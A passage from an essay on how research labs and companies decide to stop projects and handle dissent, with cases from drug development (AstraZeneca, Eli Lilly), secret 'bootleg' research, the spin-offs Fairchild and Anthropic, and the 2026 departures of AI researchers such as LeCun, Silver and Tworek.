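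Kodak's problem conferences continued after Mees, but it is less clear whether the freedom to choose problems did. Weekly division meetings grew to as many as 200 people, and the number of administrators grew too. In 1959 Mees complained of a constant drive toward planning and called himself "a convinced heretic". The next three research directors had made their careers in traditional photographic research. When Steven Sasson built a digital camera in the lab in 1975, his manager called it cute and told him not to tell anyone about it.

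Intel's culture of confrontation lasted as long as Grove was in charge, and employees still talked about it long after he stepped down. But when Pat Gelsinger, who had worked under Grove, came back as chief executive in 2021, he promised to restore the "Grovian" culture, so he evidently thought Intel had lost it.

At IBM, Learson had used disagreement to force a choice between two plans. He became chief executive in 1971, the year a task force chose Future Systems, yet a former executive remembered that project as the time when criticism became dangerous. IBM kept a formal version of Learson's practice for decades. A manager could "non-concur" with another department's plan, which held it up until someone more senior resolved the dispute. Louis Gerstner, who took over in 1993, recounts in *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?* (2002) that this let almost anyone stall a decision.

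## Do formal rules for reviewing and stopping projects work?

IBM's rule for objecting to plans ended up helping people stall them, and few labs keep good enough records to show whether such rules do more good than harm. Drug companies are an exception. They run many similar projects, decide at fixed points whether to continue each one, and usually find out eventually whether the drug works. Phase I trials test a new drug on a small number of people, mainly to see whether it is safe. Phase II trials test it on as many as a few hundred patients to see whether it also works. Phase III trials can involve several thousand patients, and if they go well, the company can apply for permission to sell the drug.

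Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average clinical trial costs of $15 million for phase I, $24 million for phase II and $86 million for phase III. A company that drops a bad drug after phase I therefore saves about $110 million compared with one that drops it after phase III. Many companies try to drop bad drugs early by using stopping rules, which specify in advance the results that will end a project or force a review of it.

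### AstraZeneca's five tests

Mene Pangalos joined the drug company AstraZeneca in 2010 to run its early research. In IDEA Collider's interview *Mene Pangalos, AstraZeneca*, he describes reviewing all the projects the company had run between 2005 and 2010. AstraZeneca was one of the most productive companies in the industry by the number of drugs it put into trials, but the second least productive by the number it launched.

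Pangalos blamed the company for giving its scientists credit for the number of candidate drugs they produced, which made them very good at getting a drug to the next stage. When a drug showed signs of being unsafe, teams lowered the dose, usually until the drug no longer worked, according to BiotechDispatch's *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it*. Pangalos also remembers asking, after a schizophrenia drug had failed, whether it had ever reached the brain. Nobody knew, so they couldn't tell from the failure whether the idea behind the drug was wrong.

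From 2011 the company judged its projects by five tests, which it called the 5R framework:

- Right target: is there strong evidence that the molecule the drug acts on plays a part in the disease?
- Right tissue: does enough of the drug reach the place where it has to work, and can researchers measure this in patients?
- Right safety: have researchers looked for harmful effects as thoroughly as they can before giving the drug to people?
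- Right patient: which patients are most likely to benefit?
- Right commercial: why would anyone prescribe this drug, or pay for it, instead of what will be on the market by then?

Pangalos calls the tests "bleeding obvious" and says the hard part was applying them every time. Teams could go ahead with a gap in their evidence, but they had to say what it was and first run the experiment most likely to kill the project. The company began to celebrate "good kills", in which scientists disproved their own idea. It also rewarded scientists when a drug entered phase III. People outside Pangalos's organisation made that decision, so his teams could not approve their own work.

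AstraZeneca's success rate then rose sharply. AstraZeneca (2021) defines this rate as the share of drugs that get from preclinical work to the end of phase III. The industry averages for the first two periods come from an Endpoints News article about Pangalos's years at the company. The later figures are less trustworthy because they come from *Big Pharma Productivity Frameworks*, a second-hand summary of what companies have published.

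| Period | AstraZeneca | Industry average |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 4% | 6% |
| 2012–2016 | 19% | 4% |
| Later | 23% | 14% |

The industry average is unlikely to have more than tripled within a few years, so the last row may use a different method or group of companies. If the figures are comparable, AstraZeneca went from nearly five times the industry average to less than twice.

Modest gains at each step of development could produce the rise from 4 to 19 percent, because a drug has to get through preclinical work and three phases of trials, and the gains multiply. Raising the pass rate at each of the four steps from 45 to 66 percent would raise the share of drugs that pass them all from 4 to 19 percent. Few drugs could have gone through every step under the new rules by 2016, so many of those that reached the end of phase III in 2012–2016 must have started under the old ones.

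A company can raise its success rate without producing more drugs. A company that starts 100 candidates with a 4 percent success rate ends up with four drugs, and one that starts 20 with a 19 percent rate also ends up with about four, though it spends far less to get them. Pangalos says there were far fewer candidates each year after the change.

Much else changed at AstraZeneca in those years. A new chief executive arrived at the end of 2012 and concentrated research on cancer, respiratory disease, and heart, kidney and metabolic disease. Neuroscience and infections together fell to less than 5 percent of the research budget. Pangalos's organisation shrank from about 5,000 people to about 2,500. Dropping fields where drugs often fail would raise the average success rate even if reviews got no better. *Six decades of evidence*, a contribution to a dispute about animal testing, points out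 that AstraZeneca also changed how it chose patients, measured doses and tested for safety, so the figures cannot isolate one cause. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objected that the drugs in the data were conventional types aimed at well-established targets, and that new biology would be a harder test.

The company's own employees, who also held shares in it, calculated the results, though they did publish a very unflattering figure for 2005–2010. Their diagnosis, that people moved projects forward because they got credit for doing so, is more convincing than the size of the improvement. Changing the reward very likely made some difference.

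### A unit with no stake in continuing

The American company Eli Lilly gave early drug testing to Chorus, a small unit within the company that operates independently (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015, *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*). Chorus takes a drug from its selection as a candidate to the first good evidence of whether it works in patients. Its staff design the studies and pay outside firms to carry out most of them.

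An ordinary project team prepares for success from the start, for example by working out how to manufacture the drug in bulk. Chorus postpones as much of this work as possible and looks for the cheapest experiment that could show the drug doesn't work. Its staff hand over the drugs that pass and move on to other drugs, so nobody's career depends on a particular drug surviving.

Eric Bonabeau, Neil Bodick and Robert Armstrong published early results from Chorus in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008. Chorus used about a tenth of Lilly's spending on early development but supplied a much larger share of the drugs heading for late-stage trials. It was almost twice as fast as the standard process and cost less than a third as much. Bodick and Armstrong worked for Lilly, and Bodick had helped to found Chorus.

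These figures probably overstate Chorus's advantage, because Lilly has to pay some of the avoided costs later. Suppose the standard process costs $20 million a drug, including $8 million to prepare for large trials. Chorus skips the preparation and spends $12 million, a saving of 40 percent. But if two drugs in ten pass, Lilly must then spend $8 million preparing each of them. The total for ten drugs is $136 million instead of $200 million, a saving of 32 percent. The two successful drugs may also reach large trials later than they would have under the standard process.

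Lilly also didn't assign drugs to the two routes at random. If Chorus received drugs that were easy to test quickly, it would have looked faster however it was organised. And a drug that passes an early test may still never reach patients. The best comparison would follow similar drugs from both routes until regulators approved them or Lilly dropped them, and count all the money spent on them.

### Companies with nothing else to work on

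Guedj and Scharfstein asked whether managers find it harder to stop a project when they have no others. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Large, established companies were developing 139 of them, and small companies with revenues below $30 million were developing the other 96. The small companies usually had no drug on the market and only one or two in development.

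In Guedj and Scharfstein's model, a company should run a phase II trial if the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost of the trial, is at least what the abandoned drug would fetch. Suppose success is worth $200 million and has a 10 percent chance, the trial costs $25 million, and the abandoned drug would fetch $1 million. Continuing would lose $5 million on average, while stopping would bring in $1 million, so the company should stop. But its managers may lose their jobs if it does. If keeping those jobs is worth $8 million to them, they will run the trial anyway. Guedj and Scharfstein note that the extra $8 million could equally represent the managers' over-optimism.

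| | Established companies | Small companies with less than $30 million in cash | Small companies with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The small companies with plenty of cash advanced three quarters of their drugs to phase II, but almost all of those drugs then stalled. Tumours shrank in about 4 percent of the patients in these companies' phase II trials, compared with 12 percent in the trials of established companies. Small companies with little cash behaved more like the established ones, presumably because they had to persuade an outsider to pay for the next trial.

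Guedj and Scharfstein's evidence doesn't support the more flattering explanation that small companies take bigger risks for bigger prizes. The small companies' drugs were no more novel on average, and the few that reached the market sold less, at $108 million in their third year against $204 million for the established companies' drugs. However, only seven of the small companies' drugs got that far.

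Reluctance to stop can't fully explain the results, however, because a company that advances too many drugs should still advance its good ones. If the 41 drugs at the cash-rich small companies had been as good as those at established companies, six or seven should have reached phase III, but only one did. Those drugs were probably worse to begin with, or the companies were less skilled at developing them. Some companies may also have been unable to afford phase III, since $30 million in cash covers only about a third of an $86 million trial.

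The comparison with small companies is uncomfortable for a lab with a single core bet, because its director may also have plenty of money and no second programme to move people to. Stopping may mean dismissing specialists whom nobody else in the company needs.

Having a second programme helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) studied more than 10,000 trial projects that American companies started between 1985 and 2019. On average, each phase finished almost a year late. Delays cost money and are rarely a good sign for a drug, yet the longer a phase overran, the less likely the company was to stop the project afterwards. A delay of one standard deviation lowered the chance of stopping by 4 percentage points, from an average of 31 percent. A lack of alternative drugs did not explain the effect.

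To check whether the delayed drugs were simply more promising, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays caused by hospitals being busy with other trials, which should be unrelated to a drug's quality. The effect was about as large. It was also twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the phase. This fits Staw's experiment with business students, but Guenzel and Liu studied actual drug decisions with real money at stake.

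The companies that persisted started fewer new projects. But their persistence also brought some drugs to market for diseases that had no good treatment, so patients were not always worse off.

### Panels and unfamiliar ideas

Review rules also determine which projects start. A panel that is good at rejecting weak proposals may reject too many unusual ones, a trade-off that Sah and Stiglitz modelled. Researchers rarely get to see rejected proposals, but *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) examines all 556 research proposals, successful and rejected, that employees of a large engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. Eight panels of senior managers and leading engineers decided how much of the requested money each proposal would get.

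Panels gave the most to moderately novel proposals and less to routine or very unusual ones. One panel member said the hardest conversations were about things the firm did not already do, because nobody knew whether it would ever make a business of them.

Criscuolo and colleagues argue that a heavy workload pushes panels towards familiar ideas, because unfamiliar ones take longer to understand. They expected panels to be more open to novelty if their members had more varied expertise, or if one member came from the applicant's own office. That member may understand the proposal better, or may just be doing a colleague a favour. ESMT Berlin, where one of the researchers works, describes the selection process as biased.

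The order of the agenda mattered too. Bocconi University's *Why firms smash innovative research and development projects* describes a follow-up study of 763 decisions by one of the panels. The panel was less likely to fund a proposal if it had just funded the previous one, even though that decision had no bearing on the proposal's merits.

The study measured how much money proposals got, not how well the projects turned out, so panels may have been right to be wary of the most novel ones. The projects were small, averaging less than $25,000 in 2008, and most aimed to improve engineering methods. A panel deciding on a core bet would have more time for each proposal, but its members would have much more to lose.

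The panels could also compromise by funding only part of a proposal. Criscuolo and colleagues open with a scene, pieced together from records and interviews, in which a panel disagrees about a proposal to design quieter intensive-care rooms. The meeting is running late, so the chair suggests funding 30 percent of it, and everyone nods. This avoids a conflict, but if 30 percent doesn't cover the minimum work needed to judge the idea, the panel has paid for an inconclusive test. A smaller, complete experiment would be a better compromise.

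### Appointed and sincere critics

Some organisations make criticism part of a review by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan whatever they think of it. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on this practice, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they heard a critique of an expert's recommendation than when they heard the recommendation alone. A more elaborate method, in which someone builds a full counter-plan on opposite assumptions, had no reliable advantage over the recommendation alone.

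An appointed critic seems to be less useful than a sincere one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued in 1986 that dissent improves decisions because "more alternatives are considered" (quoted by Criscuolo and colleagues). In 2001 Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared small groups in which one member argued against the majority. In some groups the dissenter appeared sincere, while in others everyone knew that the dissenter had been asked to play devil's advocate. Depending on the group, members knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's real opinion.

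Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more original ones, than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. Devil's advocates had less effect even when they were known to believe what they argued, so the role itself seems to weaken the message. In a related experiment published the same year, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for their original view.

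Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth and colleagues compared one with a sincere critic, so both results can be true. Neither result is much evidence about disputes that last for years between people who depend on each other for promotion. But a battery lab that asks a ceramics enthusiast to spend an afternoon attacking ceramics could easily end up more confident in them, with a record showing that it considered the objections. It would do better to find a chemist who really doubts ceramics and give her time to prepare. AstraZeneca's "good kills" are a different remedy, because they give the people who know a project best a reason to look for its faults.

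### When nobody agrees what success is

Suppose the battery lab decides in January that it will drop a ceramic recipe unless nine out of ten cells survive 500 charges by December. If only seven survive, the recipe's supporters will want to repeat the test, and they can always find a flaw in the first one. If a hopeless recipe has a 20 percent chance of passing by luck, it has a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The lab can set the number of attempts in January, before anyone knows who will need extra ones.

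A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) recommends that drug companies do the same and set thresholds for ending a project as well as for advancing it, because teams otherwise tend to reinterpret ambiguous phase II results. One of its examples is KRAS G12C inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs that shrank tumours in patients who had already had many other treatments. Shrinking a tumour does not always help the patient live longer, so a stopping rule that counted only shrinkage would have allowed such drugs to advance.

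Even in drug research, Guedj and Scharfstein say, trials don't really succeed or fail, because reasonable people often interpret the results differently. Many decisions to stop also have little to do with whether the drug works. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells analysis software to drug developers, found that business decisions were the leading reason for ending phase III trials early. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* (2026) reports that terminations of phase II and III trials roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, partly for such reasons. So a rise in stopped projects is poor evidence that companies have become better at spotting weak drugs.

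Drug developers can agree that patients should live longer or feel better, but a research programme that aims to understand something may have no measure that both its supporters and its critics accept. The programme will probably pass a stopping rule written by its supporters and fail one written by its critics. The lab can measure something easier instead, as interpretability researchers have done with proxy tasks on today's models, but people will then argue about whether success on the substitute shows progress towards the real goal.

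A lab in this position can still set a review date and a spending limit in advance, and give the decision to someone who did not start the programme. It can also ask supporters and critics to write down what they expect to see by that date. If the supporters' predictions keep failing while the critics' come true, the reviewers have some evidence to judge by, even without an agreed threshold. They should also ask Pangalos's question about the schizophrenia drug, whether a failure would show that the idea was wrong or only that the experiment was.

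The reviewers still have to judge how many failed predictions are too many. RCA's colour television would have missed almost any reasonable sales target for its first five years.

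## What do researchers do when the lab rejects their idea?

When a lab rejects an idea, some researchers accept the decision, some keep working on the idea in secret, and others leave to pursue it elsewhere. Working in secret lets them gather evidence before they raise the idea with their managers again, but it suits only ideas that a few people can test cheaply. Leaving takes more money, which has recently been easy to find in AI. In 2026, investors gave more than $1 billion each to two new companies whose founders disagreed with the industry's reliance on language models.

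### Working in secret

Bootlegging is research that employees do without official approval but with the aim of benefiting the company. Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) studied it at a large technology company they call Neptune. Neptune audited how its researchers spent their time and, unlike Google or the manufacturer 3M, gave them no time for their own projects. *Going Underground* draws on interviews with 25 senior scientists and engineers and 10 research managers, and on an anonymous survey sent in 2010 to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on Neptune's technical career track. Of the 408 replies, 238 were complete enough to analyse.

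One engineer described proposing a product with a colleague. Their managers said that others had tried the idea years ago and consumers would hate it, so the pair made some by hand and gave it to people who lived nearby. When the managers turned it down again, the pair told them that nine of the ten people thought it was fantastic. Having data, the engineer said, "changes the whole power balance". Many employees believe they need solid data before they speak up, and bootlegging is one way to get it.

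The survey asked how far people agreed with statements such as "I am running several pet projects", and what share of a typical week they had spent on unofficial projects in 2010 and in 2007. The 2007 average was 14 percent. If that was typical of all 600 senior scientists, Neptune was paying for the equivalent of 84 of them to work full-time on unofficial projects. Imperial College Business School's *Multinationals are rich in R&D talent* says that the company, which spent about $2 billion a year on research and development, had not known it was doing so.

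Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal measured success by the rating that a committee of managers gave each person every year for contributions to new products and processes. About a quarter of the sample had the top rating. People who had spent 23 percent of their time on secret work in 2007, instead of the average 14 percent, were 17 percent more likely to have the top rating in 2010. That figure applies to people with favourable prospects, who had already earned a top rating and worked at headquarters in a strong unit.

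Successful people may get more freedom, so Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal checked whether secret work or high ratings came first. Secret work in 2007 predicted ratings in 2010, but ratings in 2008 and 2009 did not predict secret work in 2010. The researchers concluded that secret work improves performance rather than the reverse. The test is weaker than it sounds because people were recalling 2007 three years later, and someone with a new top rating may remember doing more secret work than they did. With a sample of 238, the researchers could also easily have missed a modest effect of ratings on secret work.

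A bigger problem is that Neptune limited how many people could get the top rating, so each one awarded left fewer for everyone else. The study is decent evidence that bootlegging helped individuals do better than their colleagues, but it can't show whether the company gained more from those 84 scientists' worth of time than it would have from official projects.

Even for individuals, extra secret work helped only in units with many top-rated staff and in units where colleagues were bootlegging too. Elsewhere it made no difference. Partway through the study, Neptune introduced stricter reviews of early ideas, and people who increased their secret work in those years became less likely to get the top rating. The study had no comparison group without the new rules, so the reviews may not be the reason. But if the pattern is real, bootlegging helps least in strict labs, even though that is where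 people with unpopular ideas have the greatest need for it.

Neptune later set up a fund for its researchers' early ideas. According to Imperial College Business School, where two of the study's authors worked, the fund led to several new products. Such a fund is a promising way to bring secret work into the open, although the school has an interest in showing that its research was useful.

People work in secret for reasons other than dissent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mining Underground Innovation* reports that 45 percent of research and development employees surveyed at the carmaker Ford had developed a project without a manager's consent between 2018 and 2021. *The nature of underground innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025), a study that Ford paid for, distinguishes three motives. "Missionary" projects aim to change what the company does, "user" projects solve a problem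 in the employee's own work, and "exploratory" projects satisfy curiosity. A manager who discovers a secret project therefore shouldn't assume that its owner objects to the official programme. Only people with a missionary motive actively spread their results, so the company may never hear of a useful tool that someone built for their own work.

### Gallium nitride at Nichia

Shuji Nakamura's bright blue light-emitting diode is one of the best-known inventions by a researcher who ignored an order to stop. In the 1980s manufacturers could make bright red ones but not the blue ones they needed to produce white light. Nakamura worked at Nichia, a small Japanese chemical company, and in 1988 he persuaded its founder, Nobuo Ogawa, to spend several million dollars on the problem.

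Most researchers were trying zinc selenide because they could grow its crystals with few defects, while gallium nitride crystals were full of them. Nakamura chose gallium nitride anyway, partly because he wanted a doctorate and could publish more easily in a field with few competitors. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled a 1992 conference in Japan where about 500 people attended the talks on zinc selenide and fewer than ten attended those on gallium nitride. His choice illustrates Kitcher's point that ambition can lead people to work on a neglected method.

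Ogawa's son-in-law then took over as president and, by Nakamura's account, told him to stop, but Nakamura carried on. He had rebuilt his equipment so that a second stream of gas pushed the ingredients down onto the hot surface where the crystal grew, which produced much better crystals. Nichia announced a bright blue diode in 1993, and Nakamura shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2014. He had left for the University of California in 1999 and later sued Nichia for a share of the profits. A Tokyo court awarded him 20 billion yen, but he settled for about 840 million. Nichia argued that the disputed patent was worth little and that his colleagues had contributed a great deal.

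Nakamura's success doesn't show that labs should tolerate defiance. He had the founder's money and his own equipment, which few bootleggers have. Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano, who shared his prize, had made crucial advances with gallium nitride openly at Nagoya University, so the material might have succeeded without him, though perhaps later.

Success stories also leave out what the failures cost. Suppose 100 researchers each secretly use $200,000 of a company's time and materials, and two of them produce something worth $5 million. The company has spent $20 million to gain $10 million, but people will only hear about the two successes. If each success were worth $50 million, the company would be $80 million ahead. People might hear much the same stories in both cases, such as the one about Tetsuya Mizoguchi of Toshiba, who developed an early laptop in secret after managers had rejected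 the idea.

AI researchers can test small ideas on the side, but they can't train a large model unnoticed because it takes thousands of processors for weeks. Someone who thinks the whole approach is wrong usually has to persuade the company or leave.

### When disagreement produces a new firm

Suppose an idea costs $20 million to develop. The employer thinks it would bring in $10 million, so it rejects the idea. The employee who proposed it thinks it would bring in $30 million, for a profit of $10 million. By her estimate, she should leave if founding a firm adds less than $10 million to the cost. If the employer's estimate is correct, she will lose $10 million plus whatever she spent on founding the firm.

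Economists call the result a spin-off, a new firm founded by people who left an established one in the same industry. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) models how disagreement leads to spin-offs. In the model, a team of managers tries to find the best strategy for their firm. Each manager keeps receiving imperfect evidence about what it is, and the firm adopts a weighted average of their views. A manager expects the firm to lose an amount equal to the square of the gap between its strategy and the one they think is best. When that loss reaches the cost of founding a firm, the manager leaves.

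For example, a battery lab might have ten teams to divide between ceramic and polymer batteries. One chemist thinks eight should work on polymer, and her colleagues think three should. If losses are measured in millions of dollars and founding a new firm costs $10 million, what she does depends on how much say she has in the division.

| Her weight in the decision | Teams on polymer | Gap from her choice | Loss she expects ($ million) | What she does |
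|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 3 | 9 | Stays |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 16 | Leaves |
| None | 3 | 5 | 25 | Leaves |

The chemist can leave because a reorganisation has reduced her influence, even if she hasn't changed her mind about the polymer. Klepper and Thompson use this to explain why spin-offs are more common around the time a firm gets a new chief executive or owner.

The model first has to explain why the disagreement lasts. An earlier paper, *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), noted that "disagreements are not possible among rational actors that talk to each other". If everyone reports their evidence honestly and weighs it correctly, they should end up agreeing. Disagreement lasts in the later model because one manager has better evidence than the others, who cannot tell and so give it too little weight. Early on, nobody has learned enough to disagree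 much, and after many years the others have worked out the right strategy too. Departures are therefore most likely in a firm's middle age. In several industries, the rate at which firms produced spin-offs did rise until the firms were about 14 years old and then tended to fall.

Klepper and Thompson also collected histories of leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. In 1906 the head of sales and the chief engineer at Olds Motor Works left after the owners withdrew support for their new four-cylinder car. Three years later their new partner did not want to produce another of their designs, so they helped found Hudson to make it. Spectra-Physics, a laser company, looked into a miniature version of its helium-neon laser and decided against it. A research manager who had worked on the project left and helped found Uniphase, whose small lasers made hand-held scanners possible.

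These examples were chosen for their success, and much of the evidence comes from the founders, who have reason to remember their old bosses as short-sighted. "Disagreement" here also covers more than disputes over strategy, which are a stated cause for only five of the 13 semiconductor firms on Klepper and Thompson's list. Most of the others came out of conflicts with management, often after a takeover, and some founders were unhappy with their stock options.

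Spin-offs tend to outperform other new firms, but this doesn't show that their founders were right and their employers wrong. Klepper and Thompson assume in their model that the people who leave are better informed, and they admit that superior spin-offs are "virtually built into the model". *Optimal Project Rejection and New Firm Start-ups* offers an explanation in which nobody makes a mistake. An established firm sensibly rejects projects that don't fit what it already owns, and start-ups take them up. Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many spin-offs have also been founded by people who wanted to continue with a technology their employer was abandoning.

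### Shockley and Fairchild

The most famous spin-off began with a disagreement about which silicon device to build. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, opened a semiconductor laboratory in California in 1956 with money from Beckman Instruments. He hired excellent young scientists, including Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, to make silicon transistors. He then moved much of the effort to a four-layer diode, a switch that interested him more but was very hard to manufacture. His staff wanted to finish the transistor.

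They also found Shockley difficult to work for. After one minor accident, he suspected sabotage and wanted employees to take lie-detector tests. A group of them asked Arnold Beckman, who controlled the money, to put someone else in charge of the lab. When Beckman left Shockley in control, eight of them resigned and founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957 with backing from a camera and defence company, Fairchild Camera and Instrument.

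Fairchild was selling silicon transistors within a year and soon became a pioneer of the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip. Shockley's lab never made a profit. The eight were clearly right about the transistor, but they might have stayed under a more reasonable manager, or left an equally difficult one with good technical judgement.

Fairchild soon had dissenters of its own. According to Klepper and Thompson, Moore, by then its head of research, did not recognise the full potential of integrated circuits. In 1961 two groups left to found Amelco and Signetics. Noyce and Moore left in 1968 to found Intel, partly because Fairchild struggled to turn its research into products. Fairchild eventually produced 24 spin-offs.

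### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. He has said the founders were convinced that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them safe would take more than enlarging them. People often describe the departure as a split over safety, which is only roughly right. Amodei has denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling AI, and has said it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

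In a friendly announcement at the time, OpenAI said that it supported the move and that the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

The two sides agreed on the central technical question. Both expected larger language models to become much more capable, and Amodei's group had done much of the work that convinced OpenAI of this. They disagreed about how a company should pursue larger models and whom to trust with them. Because the dispute was about goals and how to handle risk, a better experiment could not have settled it.

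### LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun disagreed with Meta about the approach itself. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spent 12 years at Meta, where he founded the research lab FAIR and served as chief AI scientist. He argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world. He wants to build "world models", which predict the results of an action and can use those predictions to plan.

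A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but no system can predict every pixel of the next moment of a video. If someone drops a bottle, an observer knows that it will fall but not where each droplet will go. A system that has to guess all the details produces a blurry average. LeCun's method, called JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the scene and leaves out details that nobody could predict. *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (The Next Web, 2026) also reports his claim that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as all the text on the internet contains. Much of the visual data is redundant, as LeCun accepts, so comparing the raw quantities proves little.

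LeCun's influence at Meta fell in 2025. The company's Llama 4 large language model (LLM) did badly that spring, and in June Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead its work on advanced models. Wang became LeCun's boss, at least formally. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises a Financial Times interview in which LeCun called the new recruits "completely LLM-pilled". He suspected that many people at Meta wanted him to stop calling language models a dead end. Meta also tightened its control over research publications and cut 600 jobs in its AI division, including those of some senior FAIR directors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). LeCun announced in November that he was leaving.

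Meta said it made the cuts to move faster. Wang told staff in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. This is a reasonable aim for a company behind its competitors, but some of those conversations would have been with people who disagreed.

LeCun's account has become milder. In July 2026 he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and its technology chief had both backed his research, but that the company had concentrated on catching up on language models. He also said that world models would first be useful for controlling factories and engines, which is not Meta's business. That fits the theory that firms reject projects they can't use. LeCun had some reason to be polite, since he had said when he left that Meta would be a partner of his new company, but he had probably also been angry during the earlier interview.

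LeCun's departure fits Klepper and Thompson's model unusually well. He had doubted language models for years while staying at Meta, and he left after his say in its decisions had shrunk. Channels TV (2025) quotes him as saying that the start-up would "continue" a research programme he had pursued for several years, so he was saving an existing programme at least as much as starting a new one.

LeCun has not moderated his views on language models. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's belief that they would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Language models have since become much better at mathematics and programming, so it is harder to call them a dead end in general. But his examples of failure are mostly physical, such as the lack of household robots, and progress in mathematics doesn't refute those.

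### The departures of 2026

David Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence. He had led the company's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. That work produced AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Silver thinks systems that learn from human writing and human approval will be limited by what people know. One of AlphaGo's winning moves looked like a mistake to every expert commentator, so a system trained to please those experts might have learned to avoid it.

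DeepMind has not described any disagreement with David Silver. A spokesperson told Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, that Silver's contributions had been "invaluable". Silver also worked on DeepMind's Gemini language models, and he argued for a different method on a podcast the company produced. DeepMind may never have rejected his idea, and may have supported reinforcement learning as one part of its programme while he wanted it to be the main one.

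Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on models that reason before answering, also left in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* quotes him as wanting to do research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". He said in a later interview that all the major labs were refining the same design, the transformer, which underlies today's language models (The Decoder, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*). He blamed the competition to have the best model, the need to justify spending on processors, and rigid divisions between teams. He also thought very high pay made researchers afraid to risk their jobs on unusual ideas.

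OpenAI disputes this account. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told the Financial Times that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. Both accounts could be true if much of that long-term research assumes that models will still be transformers. Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is looking for designs that would gain more from scaling up than transformers do, and for new ways to train them.

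### Do the new firms stay different?

Leaving preserved a rejected idea at Hudson and Uniphase, and the founders had a product to sell fairly soon. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, will probably take longer to have one. He expects early versions within about a year of its founding and full-scale systems a few years later. The company raised $1.03 billion when it had about a dozen employees, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*. If it spent $250 million a year, the money would last about four years. It would then need new investors, who would probably compare its results with what language models could do by then.

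Anthropic shows how strong the commercial pressure can be. OpenAI had expected Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, to focus less on products, but training large models costs so much that Anthropic soon needed customers and billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. It now competes directly with OpenAI in much the same business, and Tworek has praised its programming tools. Anthropic did not abandon a rival scientific approach, because its founders had never rejected language models.

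Firms with a different technical approach have more protection at first because they have no users to lose or product to defend. Silver's company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that four of its senior recruits had worked with him at DeepMind. A team of that quality can give an approach the critical mass that one dissenter inside a large company would lack. But the firm gets its computing power from Google Cloud, which shares a parent company with DeepMind. Google can therefore earn money from Silver's approach without pursuing it, and Silver depends on a supplier whose own researchers compete with him.

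Researchers who leave sometimes return. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reports that Murati said her company had parted ways with Zoph, so the moves may have had little to do with research. They still show how easily an established company can hire away a start-up's staff, which is a risk for an unfashionable approach that may depend on only a few people.

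When investors readily fund new firms, smaller disagreements are enough to make people leave. More ideas get tried, but the old company loses critics who might have stayed and argued. Hirschman would add that it learns little from their resignations. Klepper and Thompson expect other firms, including the former employers, to copy spin-offs that succeed. Meta could eventually return to world models in this way, though it would be several years late and would no longer have LeCun.

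In July and September 2026, AMI and Ineffable were still committed to the approaches their founders had left their previous labs to pursue. Neither had yet needed to use its results to raise money.

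## How did interpretability teams handle doubts about their main method?

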